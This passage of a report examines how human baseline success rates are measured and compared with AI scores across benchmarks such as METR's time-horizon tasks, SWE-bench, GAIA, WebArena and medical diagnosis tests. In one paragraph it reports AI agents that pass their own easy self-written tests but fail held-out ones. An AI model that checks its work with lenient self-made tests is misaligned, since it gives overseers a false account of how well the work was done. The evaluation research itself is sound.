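Jaffe and Sherburn checked whether separating research from coding hurt an AI model's performance. Opus 4.8 performed about as well when it did both jobs itself as when it directed the Coder. This suggests the separation did not lower the model's score much, but a human researcher who normally learns by reading their own code and logs could lose more from it. TasteVal's bar is therefore best understood as how well strong researchers perform when directing a particular AI programmer. It does not show how well they would do alone, or with AI helping them choose the experiments.

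### How marking errors limit everyone's score

Once people have done the work, someone has to mark it. Suppose they truly succeed in a share $q$ of their attempts. The marker passes a share $s$ of the good attempts and, by mistake, a share $f$ of the bad ones. The measured success rate is

$$m = sq + f(1-q).$$

A person who never fails has $q = 1$ and a measured success rate of $s$. If the marker wrongly rejects 7% of good work, this person scores 93% and misses a fixed threshold of 95% solely because of marking errors.

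Ambiguous instructions have the same effect. Suppose 10 of 100 tasks can reasonably be read two ways, the marker accepts only one reading, and half of the participants choose the other. Even participants who make no mistakes will then average 95%. If three other tasks have faulty tests that reject every answer, the average falls to 92%.

Marking errors can be much larger than this. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,302 recordings of AI agents attempting tasks on websites, such as finding an item for sale and making an offer. Experts judged whether each attempt had succeeded. The fixed rules used in the original tests passed only 55.9% of the attempts that the experts considered successful. A rule might, for example, accept only one particular listing when another would also satisfy the request. If the rules missed the same share of people's successes, someone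 who completed every task would score about 56%.

AI judges missed fewer successes but accepted more failures. Experts considered about 30% of the attempts passed by the most precise judge to be failures. When a second expert reviewed one agent's attempts on one set of tasks, the two experts agreed on success 89.3% of the time. With this much disagreement, whether a system has reached 93% or 95% is hardly worth arguing over.

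A human-relative threshold copes better with these errors, provided they affect people and AI equally. If $s$ and $f$ are the same for both, subtracting one measured rate from the other gives

$$m_{\text{H}} - m_{\text{AI}} = (s-f)(q_{\text{H}} - q_{\text{AI}}).$$

The errors shrink the gap but do not reverse it, as long as the marker passes good work more often than bad. With $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$, for example, people who truly succeed 95% of the time score about 86%, and an AI system that truly succeeds 85% of the time scores about 77%. Both would fail a 95% threshold, but the people would still score higher. This is an advantage of measuring people on the same tasks, but it disappears if the marker is more lenient towards either the people or the AI system.

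### When maintainers review the code

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) suggests that automated tests can be more lenient towards AI. SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from real problems in public software projects and grades solutions with automated tests. In practice, a project's maintainers also have to accept the code, so METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes) as they would in their normal work. It also gave them 47 of the original human-written patches, which the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know who had written each patch.

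Maintainers accepted only about 68% of the human patches, but all of them count as successes under the automated tests. The human success rate is therefore either about 68% or 100%, depending on the scoring method. Under maintainer review, a fixed threshold of 80% would fail code that the projects had already found good enough to use.

Most of the rejected code was probably close to acceptable. The maintainers judged that the human patches were, on average, about 90% of the way to something they would accept. METR takes this as a sign that the final decision is partly subjective. The patches may also have met the standards of their time but not those of today's reviewers.

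METR adjusted the AI results by dividing them by the human acceptance rate of 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, for example, its adjusted score is $34/68 = 50\%$. This is a sensible way to allow for strict reviewers, but the human rate is based on only 47 patches. The usual formula for sampling error gives a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 81% for the human rate, which would put the adjusted score in the example between about 42% and 62%. METR's margins of error do not include this uncertainty.

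Even after the adjustment, reviewers would not have accepted roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The tests therefore predicted acceptance less well for AI patches than for human ones, so the errors do not cancel as they do in the formula above. An AI system could match people on the tests and still fall well short of them in review.

METR warns against treating this as an equal comparison between people and AI. Programmers usually revise a patch after feedback, but the models could submit only once. The reviewers may have recognised some of the old human patches, which would favour the people. However, METR also told reviewers not to penalise patches that lacked new tests, which favoured the models. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

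### Asking experts to keep checking

Faulty tasks and hurried people both lower the human success rate, and an ordinary trial cannot easily separate the two effects. One proposal, from an online discussion of METR's results, is to measure the ceiling of human performance instead. Testers would hire experts in the field and tell them to keep testing their work until they were very confident it was correct. The testers would then give AI systems similar instructions and compare the success rates. Ideally, they would also repair the tasks and improve the trial until the experts succeeded more than 95% of the time.

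The reasoning is that neither people nor AI systems normally aim for such high reliability, and that METR's tasks probably have too many faults for success rates of 95% or more to mean much. If careful experts repeatedly fail a task, the testers have good reason to inspect it. If the experts succeed after ordinary baseliners failed, the baseliners probably failed partly because they were careless or short of time.

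Running the human trial would be expensive. In TasteVal, the average human attempt cost $9,123, including a salary of $119 an hour, so the 24 attempts cost about $219,000. Suppose a trial with shorter tasks had three experts each attempt 100 tasks, taking four hours per task on average. At the same salary, their time would cost about $143,000. If careful checking doubled the working time, the cost would rise to $286,000, and every round of repairs and repeat tests would add more.

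Testers who keep revising or dropping tasks until experts pass 95% of them will get a 95% human rate partly by design, much as ARC Prize's filter guaranteed that people could solve every puzzle. The ceiling would also be too strict for ordinary work, where people stop checking much sooner. It would be more useful for jobs where mistakes are serious enough to justify the extra hours of checking.

Telling an AI system to be as careful as the human participants may not make it so. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to build software agents for business tasks such as checking invoices. In one version of the experiment, the models also wrote their own tests and used them to improve the agents. In 86 of 132 attempts, the agent reached a near-perfect score on the model's own tests, but the agents did much worse on a test the researchers had held back. An AI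 system told to continue until it is confident could therefore stop too early because its checks are too easy. People can make the same mistake, so the trial should record what both the people and the AI system checked, as well as how long they spent.

### What published results leave out

A reader can judge these effects only if the testers describe the trial. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites a complaint by Wei and colleagues (2025) that developers' reports may claim a model is "above human average" without defining the level of expertise behind the comparison. Under the standard, reports should describe the participants and how the testers got them to perform at their best. Developers without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical, and offer another point of comparison.

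Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three reports that developers had published before the standard existed. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, the model appeared to beat the experts on three of six tests and roughly match them on the other three.

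Reed and colleagues point out a flaw in one of those comparisons. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory work, the experts had to identify every correct answer to each question, but Gemini had to choose only one. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models both scored 59% on the easier, single-answer version, but 35% and 44% on the harder one. Comparing a model's score on the easier version with the experts' score on the harder one makes the model look better than it is, even if both scores are accurate.

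## How often experts succeeded in METR's software trials

METR's time-horizon study shows how much these choices matter. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 attempts by skilled people, hundreds of which failed, over a total of 2,529 hours. The researchers used the successful attempts to set the task lengths behind METR's time horizons. The human success rate was a by-product, and they consider it too low.

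### Three sets of tasks

The study had 170 tasks in three sets, and people worked under different rules in each.

| Set | Tasks | Time they take people | Who attempted them | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | METR employees | Give the right answer |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Outside professionals | Reach a target score |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Outside professionals | Score as high as possible |

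SWAA tasks are single steps, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password. HCAST tasks range from looking up a fact on Wikipedia to fixing a subtle bug in PyTorch, a machine learning library. RE-Bench consists of open-ended engineering problems from AI research, such as speeding up a training program as much as possible without changing what it does.

The outside professionals were the baseliners described earlier, who averaged about five years of relevant experience. They worked in the same computing environment as the AI systems, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. METR paid them bonuses for succeeding at a task and for finishing it faster than other baseliners. It had also checked that at least one person could complete each task from the instructions, but it left those checks out of the human results because its own staff had done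 many of them.

### The counts

On the SWAA tasks, people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts, or 95%. METR wrote 71 SWAA tasks, then removed the five that more than one person had failed. Three or four people tried each task, so if the 249 attempts cover only the tasks METR kept, including the five removed tasks would lower the success rate to between 88% and 91%. People could also keep answering a fill-in-the-blank question until they got it right or chose to skip it, so a wrong first answer did not count as a failure.

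People failed much more often on the longer tasks, but the paper gives two different success rates. The main text reports 286 successes in 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench (51%), while an appendix reports 286 successes in approximately 460 attempts at HCAST (62%). The rates differ only because the main text counts about 100 more attempts.

Kwa and colleagues do not explain the gap, but RE-Bench is the most likely source. Participants had no target to reach on it, so their attempts could add to the total without counting as successes. The main text may also include attempts that METR later threw out, for instance because someone had used a forbidden AI tool. If RE-Bench is the explanation, 62% is the better estimate of the human success rate, because the 51% figure includes about 100 attempts with no pass mark as failures.

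Both percentages combine tasks of a few minutes with tasks of many hours. Kwa and colleagues write that the success rate on longer tasks was often below 50%. Longer tasks also have the least human data. Kwa and colleagues had to rely on researchers' estimates of length for 21 HCAST tasks, and METR has since acknowledged that most of its longer tasks have no human baseline. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Rein, one of the study's researchers, attributes this partly to long tasks needing people with more specialised skills, who cost more and fail more often.

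### Why skilled people failed

Kwa and colleagues believe that a substantial fraction of the failures had causes that do not apply to AI models. Some people lacked the expertise for their task. Others gave up for unclear reasons, possibly because they were interrupted or got bored. The pay scheme also encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more.

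An invented example shows how strong this incentive could be. Suppose a baseliner is stuck on a task with a $200 bonus and thinks four more hours would give a 20% chance of success. Staying is worth $40 in expected bonus, or $10 an hour. A new two-hour task with the same bonus and a 70% chance of success is worth $70 an hour. The baseliner would earn more on average by switching, even though they might have solved the first task. The speed bonus adds to the incentive, because someone who has already spent hours on a task is unlikely to be the fastest.

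Rein adds that METR matched people to tasks by hand and sometimes got it wrong. A good engineer might never have used the one tool a task depended on. Faults in the computing setup also caused some failures. Rein therefore argues that researchers learn more from a success than from a failure, because a success proves that someone can do the task in that time.

These explanations are plausible, but the paper does not report how many failures each one accounts for, and those numbers make a large difference to the human success rate. The table shows what that rate would be if METR discarded some of the failures as irrelevant.

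| Share of failures discarded | Out of about 460 attempts | Out of 558 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 51% |
| A quarter | 69% | 58% |
| Half | 77% | 68% |
| Three-quarters | 87% | 81% |

An AI system that succeeded at 70% of these tasks would score above the human success rate in the first row and below the one in the last. METR could narrow the range by reviewing its recordings of the failed attempts. Its researchers watched 50 recordings, but the paper uses them only to describe how people spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

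Kwa and colleagues sorted a sample of AI failures by cause. Premature abandonment accounted for 8 of 31 failures by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 16 of 32 by o1, and all of these counted against the models. It would be inconsistent to excuse people for every abandoned attempt while counting the same behaviour against AI. A person who leaves for a better-paid task is a special case, because they might well have finished if the pay had favoured staying. But a person who loses interest is much closer to a model that stops early.

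### Timing only the people who finished

For most tasks, METR sets the task's length to the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, leaving out failed ones. (For two times, the geometric mean is the square root of their product.) The geometric mean suits working times because a few people take many times longer than the rest and would dominate an ordinary average.

Suppose three people try a task. One succeeds after 2 hours, another after 4.5 hours, and the third gives up after 8. The task's length is $\sqrt{2 \times 4.5} = 3$ hours. If the third person had finished after 12 hours, the length would have been about 4.8 hours. An AI model that succeeds at half of all tasks like this one would get a time horizon of 3 hours instead of 4.8, although its performance is the same.

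Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias, which makes tasks look shorter than they are and AI models look less capable, especially on long tasks, where people fail most. Because newer models succeed at more of the long tasks, the bias could also make progress look slower than it is. They accepted it partly because they had too few attempts at each task to work out how the human success rate rises with time, and partly because they considered so many of the failures irrelevant.

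Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein for AXRP, raised a related worry. People who can multiply two-digit numbers by hand take a couple of minutes, and people who can solve a simple differential equation may take about as long. Timing only those who succeed makes the two tasks look equally hard, even though far fewer people can do the second. Rein answered that METR wants to leave out differences in expertise. AI models already answer science questions that few people can, yet they have often failed at ordinary jobs with many steps. He hopes that task length captures the difficulty of doing many steps. Rein's answer is a good reason to ignore the failures of people who lack the right training, but a weaker one for ignoring a qualified engineer who worked all day and got the wrong answer.

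One alternative is survival analysis, a method from medical research for cases where a study ends before the event being studied has happened. A failure after 8 hours would count as evidence that the task takes that person more than 8 hours. METR says this would increase its measured task lengths. The usual form of the method assumes, however, that people who stop early would otherwise have taken about as long as those who continue. That is doubtful here because METR's pay scheme gave baseliners the most reason to quit when a task was going badly.

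Other errors make tasks look too long. According to METR's regularly updated results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the lengths probably overstate how long experts take in their own jobs, where they know the project. The tasks with the longest recorded times are also likely to be ones whose times came out too high, because individual human times vary widely. About 80% are within a factor of three of a task's true length, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). A rough correction for this bias in the same analysis lowered the time horizon of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, though METR describes the size of the effect as very uncertain.

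The same analysis lists accounting for failed human attempts among the changes it did not try, so it is unclear whether METR's published time horizons are too short or too long overall. But if some of those failures reflect real difficulty, using only successful times somewhat understates AI models' time horizons.

### Adjusting length for the success rate

METR has used a correction on other tests. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* defined a task's adjusted length as the human time it would take, on average, to get one success by giving the task to one randomly chosen person after another. If people succeed with probability $p$, it takes $1/p$ people on average. If each attempt takes an average of $\bar t$, including failed attempts, the adjusted length is

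$$t_{\text{adj}} = \frac{\bar t}{p}.$$

People succeeded at 72.36% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use, so METR divided OSWorld's task times by 0.7236. A task that takes a person 60 seconds then has an adjusted length of about 83 seconds.

The correction is much larger when most people fail. On the AIME, an American mathematics competition with 15 questions in three hours, METR estimated that a strong entrant would have a 98% chance of solving the first question and a 10% chance of solving the last. If the last question takes 24 minutes, its adjusted length is four hours, which is longer than the whole competition. For MATH, a collection of competition problems, the human data came from one person, Kwa, who attempted 28 questions and got 24 right.

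METR did not apply the correction to its own software tasks, again because many of the human failures seemed irrelevant to AI. It accepts that this may make its software time horizons too short compared with those in other fields.

Early quitting would limit the correction's effect in any case. Suppose 40% of people succeed at a task, and those who succeed take four hours. If the others also spend four hours before failing, the adjusted length is $4/0.4 = 10$ hours. But if they give up after one hour, the average attempt takes 2.2 hours and the adjusted length is $2.2/0.4 = 5.5$ hours. The full correction would treat every failure as evidence that the task is hard, even when a contractor quit out of boredom, while METR's current method treats every failure as uninformative. Counting only the failures that reflect the task's difficulty would be better than either, but METR would first have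 to identify them.

### When the pass mark is a human score

RE-Bench needed a different approach because its tasks have no natural end point. A training program, for example, can always be made a little faster. Baseliners had eight hours to get the best score they could, and Kwa and colleagues set the pass mark for each task at the average score of the people who had worked for seven to nine hours. They gave every task a length of eight hours.

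An AI model passes a RE-Bench attempt if it matches the average expert's score, but its time horizon depends on passing a fixed 50% or 80% of attempts. If the experts' scores are spread evenly around their average, about half of the experts would pass too. A model that passes half of its RE-Bench attempts is therefore roughly on a par with them, and a model would have to do much better than most of them did to pass 80%.

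When the pass mark is the experts' average score, one high score can raise it above what most of them achieve. If five experts score 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 1.1, the average is 0.5 and only two of them reach it. Kwa and colleagues also note that people could use AI tools on RE-Bench but not on HCAST, which may have raised the RE-Bench pass marks further.

A few tasks of this kind can have a large effect on a model's result. METR found that on four RE-Bench tasks, Opus 4.5 passed between 0% and 50% of its attempts, while its successor, Opus 4.6, passed between 86% and 100%. When METR excluded all tasks with public details, including the five RE-Bench tasks still in use, the time horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to about 7, a drop METR attributes mainly to RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of these tasks, and METR considers the high scores legitimate.

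### The baseliners' own 50% point

Kwa and colleagues also fitted a success curve to the human results, using the same method as for AI models. The baseliners' success rate fell to 50% on tasks of about 1.5 hours. The researchers would have expected around eight hours, because they paid baseliners for up to eight hours per task and, under one natural reading of "time horizon", a person given eight hours should have an eight-hour horizon.

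Expecting experts to succeed at half of eight-hour tasks within an eight-hour limit is generous, because about half of the people who can do such a task need longer. The success rate would be 50% only if everyone could do the tasks, nobody quit early and nobody submitted a wrong answer. Real experts make mistakes, so the task length at which they succeed half the time should be below eight hours even in a well-run trial, though how far below is an open question.

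Kwa and colleagues call 1.5 hours artificially low and blame the pay scheme for many of the failures. They are almost certainly right that the scheme lowered the figure. They set out to collect successful times, and a trial designed to measure people's reliability would not reward them for leaving. But the effect would have to be large to close the whole gap. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an analysis of METR's data, gives a human success rate of 22% at 16 hours, based on the fitted curve. Together with the 50% at 1.5 hours, this implies a success rate of about 29% on eight-hour tasks. To raise that to 50%, METR would have to discard about 60% of the failures as irrelevant. This may be possible, but describing the irrelevant failures as "a substantial fraction" does not establish it.

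The same analysis still uses these imperfect human results, rather than a fixed 50% or 80%, to find the task length at which people overtake a given AI model. It proposes collecting better data and, until then, checking how the conclusions change if people really succeed 50% or 80% of the time at 16 hours. This is a sensible way to use a doubtful number, but it does not make 1.5 hours a good estimate of what experts can do when they are trying hard. An estimate that is too low makes AI systems look closer to human level than they are.

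The pay scheme is less of a problem if the comparison is with freelancers, who can also drop a difficult job for an easier one.

In the original paper, the human figure of 1.5 hours was already slightly below o3's time horizon of 110 minutes. The estimates for Opus 4.6, about 7 and 12 hours, fall on either side of the eight hours that Kwa and colleagues had expected of people. A better human figure would help show whether such models have passed the baseliners' 50% point or are only close to it.

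METR could test its explanation by asking similar professionals to attempt some of the tasks, with pay that rewards them for persisting. Rein estimates that the original HCAST trial cost between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. Pay for fifty new three-hour attempts would cost about $18,000 at the $119 an hour that TasteVal used for its experts. If the success rate on two-hour tasks rose from just under 50% to 80%, for example, METR would have good reason to set the old figure aside.

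## How often experts succeed in other kinds of work

METR's trials covered software work, under a pay scheme that gave people reasons to quit. In other fields, human success rates in trials have ranged from about 20% to 92%. Doctors with a median of 12 years' experience had the 20% rate, and people with no special expertise had the 92% rate, so a low rate is not a sign that the testers recruited unskilled people. The choice of tasks and the rules of the trial affect the rate at least as much as the participants' skill does.

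### Questions that people nearly always get right

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) tests AI assistants with questions that are easy to understand but tedious to answer. One requires looking up how many people enrolled in a particular clinical trial on acne. A harder one requires finding a NASA photograph of two astronauts, identifying the astronaut group that one of them belonged to, and naming the member of that group who spent the least time in space. People typically took about 6 minutes on the simplest questions and 17 on the most complex.

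Mialon and colleagues estimated from their checks of the questions that annotators answered correctly 92% of the time. After one paid annotator had written a question and its answer, two others answered it independently. All three agreed on 68% of the questions, which went into the test, and the team corrected or dropped the rest. The team attributed the annotators' remaining errors to inadvertent mistakes.

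Dropping questions whose answers people could not agree on probably raised the rate. This seems fair, because a question with two defensible answers is a bad test of anyone, but it means the 92% applies to questions with unusually clear answers.

A bar of 92%, the human rate, is harder to reach than the usual fixed bars. GPT-4 with plug-in tools scored 15% in 2023. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) listed a score of 64.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on the 165 public questions. That score would pass a fixed bar of 50% but fail one of 80%. It is 27 percentage points below the human rate, though the human rate covers all the questions and not only the public ones.

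### Using websites and desktop programs

WebArena tests whether an AI system can complete tasks on realistic copies of websites, such as an online shop and a discussion forum. One task is to find the name and email address of the customer with a given phone number. *WebArena* (2023) reports that five computer science graduate students attempted 170 tasks, each built from a different template, and completed 133 of them (78.24%). The students received largely the same introduction as the AI models.

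Half of the students' failures were slips, such as giving the travel distance when the task asked for the travel time, or supplying a name but forgetting the email address. Without those slips, they would have succeeded about 89% of the time. The other half were more serious errors. A few tasks were impossible, and the students correctly said so every time.

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends this kind of test to a whole computer, with 369 tasks in programs such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice spreadsheet and the image editor GIMP. Computer science students who had basic computer skills but had not used this software before completed 267 of the tasks (72.36%). Their success rate varied little with the software, from 71% on everyday programs to 75% on operating system tasks.

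Xie and colleagues also gave their students 100 tasks from WebArena, and the students succeeded on 88% of them. The human baselines from the two groups of students tested on WebArena therefore differ by almost ten percentage points. Sampling error alone would not often produce so large a gap, but the groups also attempted different selections of tasks.

*VisualWebArena* (2024), a follow-up with tasks that require looking at images, found a similarly high success rate of 88.7% for seven college students on 230 tasks. Again, most of the mistakes were minor. One student put an item in the shopping cart instead of the wish list. Others gave up on finding a post after five to ten minutes because they thought the task was impossible, or named the cheapest product without checking every page of results. *VisualWebArena* suggests that a strong AI system could do better than people on these tasks.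 This is plausible, because a program needs only some computing time to read forty pages of products, which a student would find boring.

Some failures may come from the test itself. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) evaluates its system on WebArena-Verified, a re-release of WebArena with audited tasks and reference answers and more consistent scoring. The graduate students scored 78% on the original version, so comparing their result with an AI system's score on the re-release would give the AI system the benefit of repairs the students didn't have.

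### Searching for facts that are hard to find

BrowseComp consists of 1,266 questions whose answers are short and easy to check but very hard to find on the web. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that the question writers made sure that neither another person, given ten minutes, nor the AI models of the time could answer them. A low human success rate within ten minutes is therefore part of the design.

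*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports a trial in which people had much more time. Annotators could use only web search and had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. They still solved only 30% of the BrowseComp questions. All eleven AI models in the study did better, with scores ranging from 51.4% to 77.3%, the highest from ByteDance's Seed 2.0.

The AI models did not have to search for every answer, so their win is less clear than it looks. With all search tools switched off, MiniMax M2.5 still answered 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four tries. The researchers therefore wrote 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts published in the previous 90 days, too recent for the models to have learned in training. Without search, every model scored below 2% on them.

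People solved 31% of the new questions, nearly the same share as before. The best AI score fell to 43.2%, achieved by OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Eight of the eleven models still did better than the people, but the top model's lead shrank from 47 percentage points to 12. The nearly identical human rates make it unlikely that AI scores fell because the new questions were harder, and suggest that much of the earlier lead came from memorisation.

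Both human rates apply only to questions that people find hard. The researchers gave each new question to three annotators and discarded it if any of them solved it within 30 minutes. They also expected trained people to fail often, and required annotators to solve only two out of ten BrowseComp questions to qualify as question writers.

### Repeating published research

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) measures how well people and AI models can repeat the experiments in recent machine learning papers without looking at the original code. Each attempt ends with a program that should reproduce the paper's results on a clean machine. For each paper, a marking scheme written with one of its authors divides the work into small requirements and weights them by importance. The score is the weighted share of requirements the attempt meets, so it is not a success rate.

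The eight human participants had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one. Participants worked on the papers they felt most confident about, and could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. The testers collected three attempts at each of four papers, marked them after a week, and let only the best attempt at each paper continue. One of these stopped after 24 hours of work, so the main human result covers the other three papers. After 48 hours of work, the best attempts at those three averaged 41.4%. OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6% on the same papers.

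The result depends heavily on the time limit. The AI model scored higher than the people in the early hours, when they were probably still trying to understand the paper, but it made little progress after the first hour. The people overtook it only after about 24 hours, so a trial limited to one working day would have put the AI model above human level.

Probably no one could have earned full marks. Starace and colleagues think an expert needs at least several days to replicate one of these papers, so 48 hours may be too short. Participants did not see the marking scheme and had to work out from the paper which results mattered. Even the code that the original authors published would not earn full marks, because it is often incomplete or buggy and lacks the script that the test requires.

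### Diagnosing difficult cases

The lowest human rate comes from *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft AI study that turned 304 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive test. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before giving one final diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case file supplies the answers and test results. A diagnosis counts as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the true one.

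Twenty-one doctors practising in the US or the UK attempted the 56 most recent cases. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. Together they made 764 diagnoses, and 19.9% were correct. The best doctor got 41% right.

Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play a panel of five doctors with different jobs, such as choosing tests or challenging the leading diagnosis. In its most accurate setting, several of these panels work on the same case and a final panel picks the answer. Using OpenAI's o3, the system diagnosed 85.5% of all 304 cases correctly in this setting, compared with 78.6% for o3 without the panels. The human doctors saw only 56 of these cases, but the AI systems tended to do slightly better on those 56 than on the whole set, so the choice of cases does not explain the gap between the doctors and the AI systems.

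The doctors could not use search engines, AI models or any other online source of medical information. Nori and colleagues imposed this rule because the original cases are online and a doctor could have found the answer by searching for the symptoms. They acknowledge that doctors normally use such sources, consult colleagues and textbooks, and refer difficult patients to specialists. The researchers set no time limit but asked the doctors to complete as many cases as possible. The doctors spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case.

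Marking errors explain very little of the results. Microsoft's own doctors re-marked 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the automated judge on five, four of which they thought it had marked too strictly.

The study therefore shows how well generalists can diagnose, from memory and in about 12 minutes, cases that a journal picked for their difficulty. A family doctor who suspects a rare cancer and sends the patient to an oncologist has done the job properly, but would fail this test unless they also named the disease. Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether AI systems should be compared with single doctors or with whole hospital teams. All the patients were ill, so the study cannot show how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in a healthy person.

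### Expert knowledge and laboratory problems

On knowledge tests, the human success rate can depend heavily on who takes the test. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with over 15,000 questions in 57 subjects. Mialon and colleagues cite success rates of 34.5% for non-specialists and 89.8% for experts. The expert figure has to be an estimate, because nobody is an expert in all 57 subjects. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, slightly below the experts and far above the non-specialists.

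Experts do much worse on questions about laboratory work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a human-expert accuracy of 21.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test and a score of 52% for the AI model Beam. Two other models in its comparison scored higher than Beam. Beam answered only the questions without images, so the comparison with experts is uneven if they also answered those with images.

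The requirement to identify every correct answer probably makes the experts look less knowledgeable than they are. Suppose a question lists five statements, and an expert judges each of them correctly 75% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting the whole question right is

$$0.75^5 \approx 0.24.$$

Under this strict marking, an expert who is right about three out of four statements would score 24%, close to the measured figure. Strict marking is reasonable if one wrong step ruins an experiment, but a virologist in a laboratory would often notice the problem and try something else.

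Expert biologists also scored low on a related test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, even though their questions were tailored to their own areas of expertise. The *Beam Model Technical Report* cites the biosecurity organisation SecureBio as saying that a score of 31% is above these experts' median. At least half of them therefore scored below 31% within their own fields, so a better match between people and questions would not have helped much. An AI model that takes the complete test faces a different mix of questions, so 31% is only a rough bar for it.

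### The results side by side

| Work | People | Human result | AI result | Human figure from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant questions (GAIA) | Annotators without special expertise | 92% | 64.8%, Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Mialon and colleagues |
| Website tasks (WebArena) | 5 computer science graduate students | 78.2% | 14.4%, GPT-4, 2023 | *WebArena* |
| Desktop tasks (OSWorld) | Computer science students new to the software | 72.4% | 12.2%, GPT-4, 2024 | Xie and colleagues |
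| Repeating research (PaperBench) | 8 people with or studying for a PhD, best of 3 attempts | 41.4% of marks | 26.6% of marks, o1, 2025 | Starace and colleagues |
| Searches for recent facts (LiveBrowseComp) | Annotators, at least 2 hours before giving up | 31% | 43.2%, GPT-5.4, 2026 | *LiveBrowseComp* |
| Hard web searches (BrowseComp) | Annotators, at least 2 hours before giving up | 30% | 77.3%, Seed 2.0, 2026 | *LiveBrowseComp* |
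| Virology laboratory problems | Human experts | 21.1% | 52%, Beam, text only, 2026 | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| Difficult diagnoses | 21 generalist doctors without reference sources | 19.9% | 85.5%, MAI-DxO, 2025 | Nori and colleagues |

The AI results from 2023 and 2024 are too old to show what current systems can do, and the 2025 results come from models that developers have since replaced. The human results go out of date more slowly, although people allowed to use AI assistants, as in PaperBench, would probably score higher today.

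People would fall short of a fixed 80% bar in every row except the first. Applying that bar to both people and AI would mean concluding that doctors cannot diagnose and students cannot use a computer. But the low human rates have several causes, some of which have little to do with how good professionals are at their jobs.

### Why people score low

Testing people outside their specialty makes the human rate a poor guide to professional competence. On MMLU, non-specialists scored 55 percentage points below experts. The same problem affects the diagnosis study, where generalists faced cases they would normally refer to specialists, and Epoch AI's mathematics competition, where no team covered all the fields. It is milder in OSWorld, but a designer who uses GIMP every day would presumably beat a student who has never opened it, so the students' 72% success rate reflects the ability of capable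 beginners.

Missing tools distort the comparison in a similar way. The ban on reference sources probably hurt the doctors' performance more than a ban on web access would hurt a language model's, because the model has already absorbed much medical text in training. The doctors missed 80% of the cases, and the study doesn't show how many of those they would have got right with a search engine and an hour per case. A follow-up could use unpublished cases, much as *LiveBrowseComp* used recent facts, so that the doctors could look up anything they liked without finding the answer.

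Time is harder to judge, because it matters who decides to stop. If testers allow only 48 hours for a job that normally takes a week, the low score reflects the time limit. If a student gives up on a search after ten minutes, that failure would count in a real job too, unless the trial's pay or instructions encouraged people to hurry. METR's pay scheme did, and asking the doctors to complete as many cases as possible may have as well.

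Failures caused by unclear tasks should not count against anyone. In GAIA, about a third of the questions needed repair or removal after the first check, even though their writers were trying to make them unambiguous. PaperBench's hidden marking scheme causes a related problem, since a participant can do good work on a result that carries few marks. But many of the WebArena failures came from misreading clear instructions, such as reporting a distance when the question asks for a time, and people make that mistake at work too.

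Experts sometimes fail because the task is hard. The BrowseComp annotators had the tool they needed and at least two hours, and they still failed 70% of the time. The pathogen specialists mostly failed on questions from their own fields. These low rates are a fair measure of how often such people succeed at such tasks, but a poor measure of how well they do their jobs, because the testers picked the tasks for their difficulty. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 95% of ordinary patients correctly but only 20% of patients with a puzzling illness. If one patient in a hundred has such an illness, the doctor is right about 94% of the time overall. An AI system could match the doctor's 20% on puzzling illnesses and still be useless for the other 99 patients.

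This makes some rows of the table much easier to use than others. The rates for BrowseComp and GAIA come from people who could use the web as they normally would, on tasks whose answers are easy to check. They are reasonable bars for an AI system meant to do that kind of search. The 19.9% for diagnosis reflects a shortage of specialists, missing reference sources, little time per case and very hard cases. A system that exceeds it has passed a test that most doctors fail, but the figure does not measure how often doctors succeed in general.

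### When experts choose between two pieces of work

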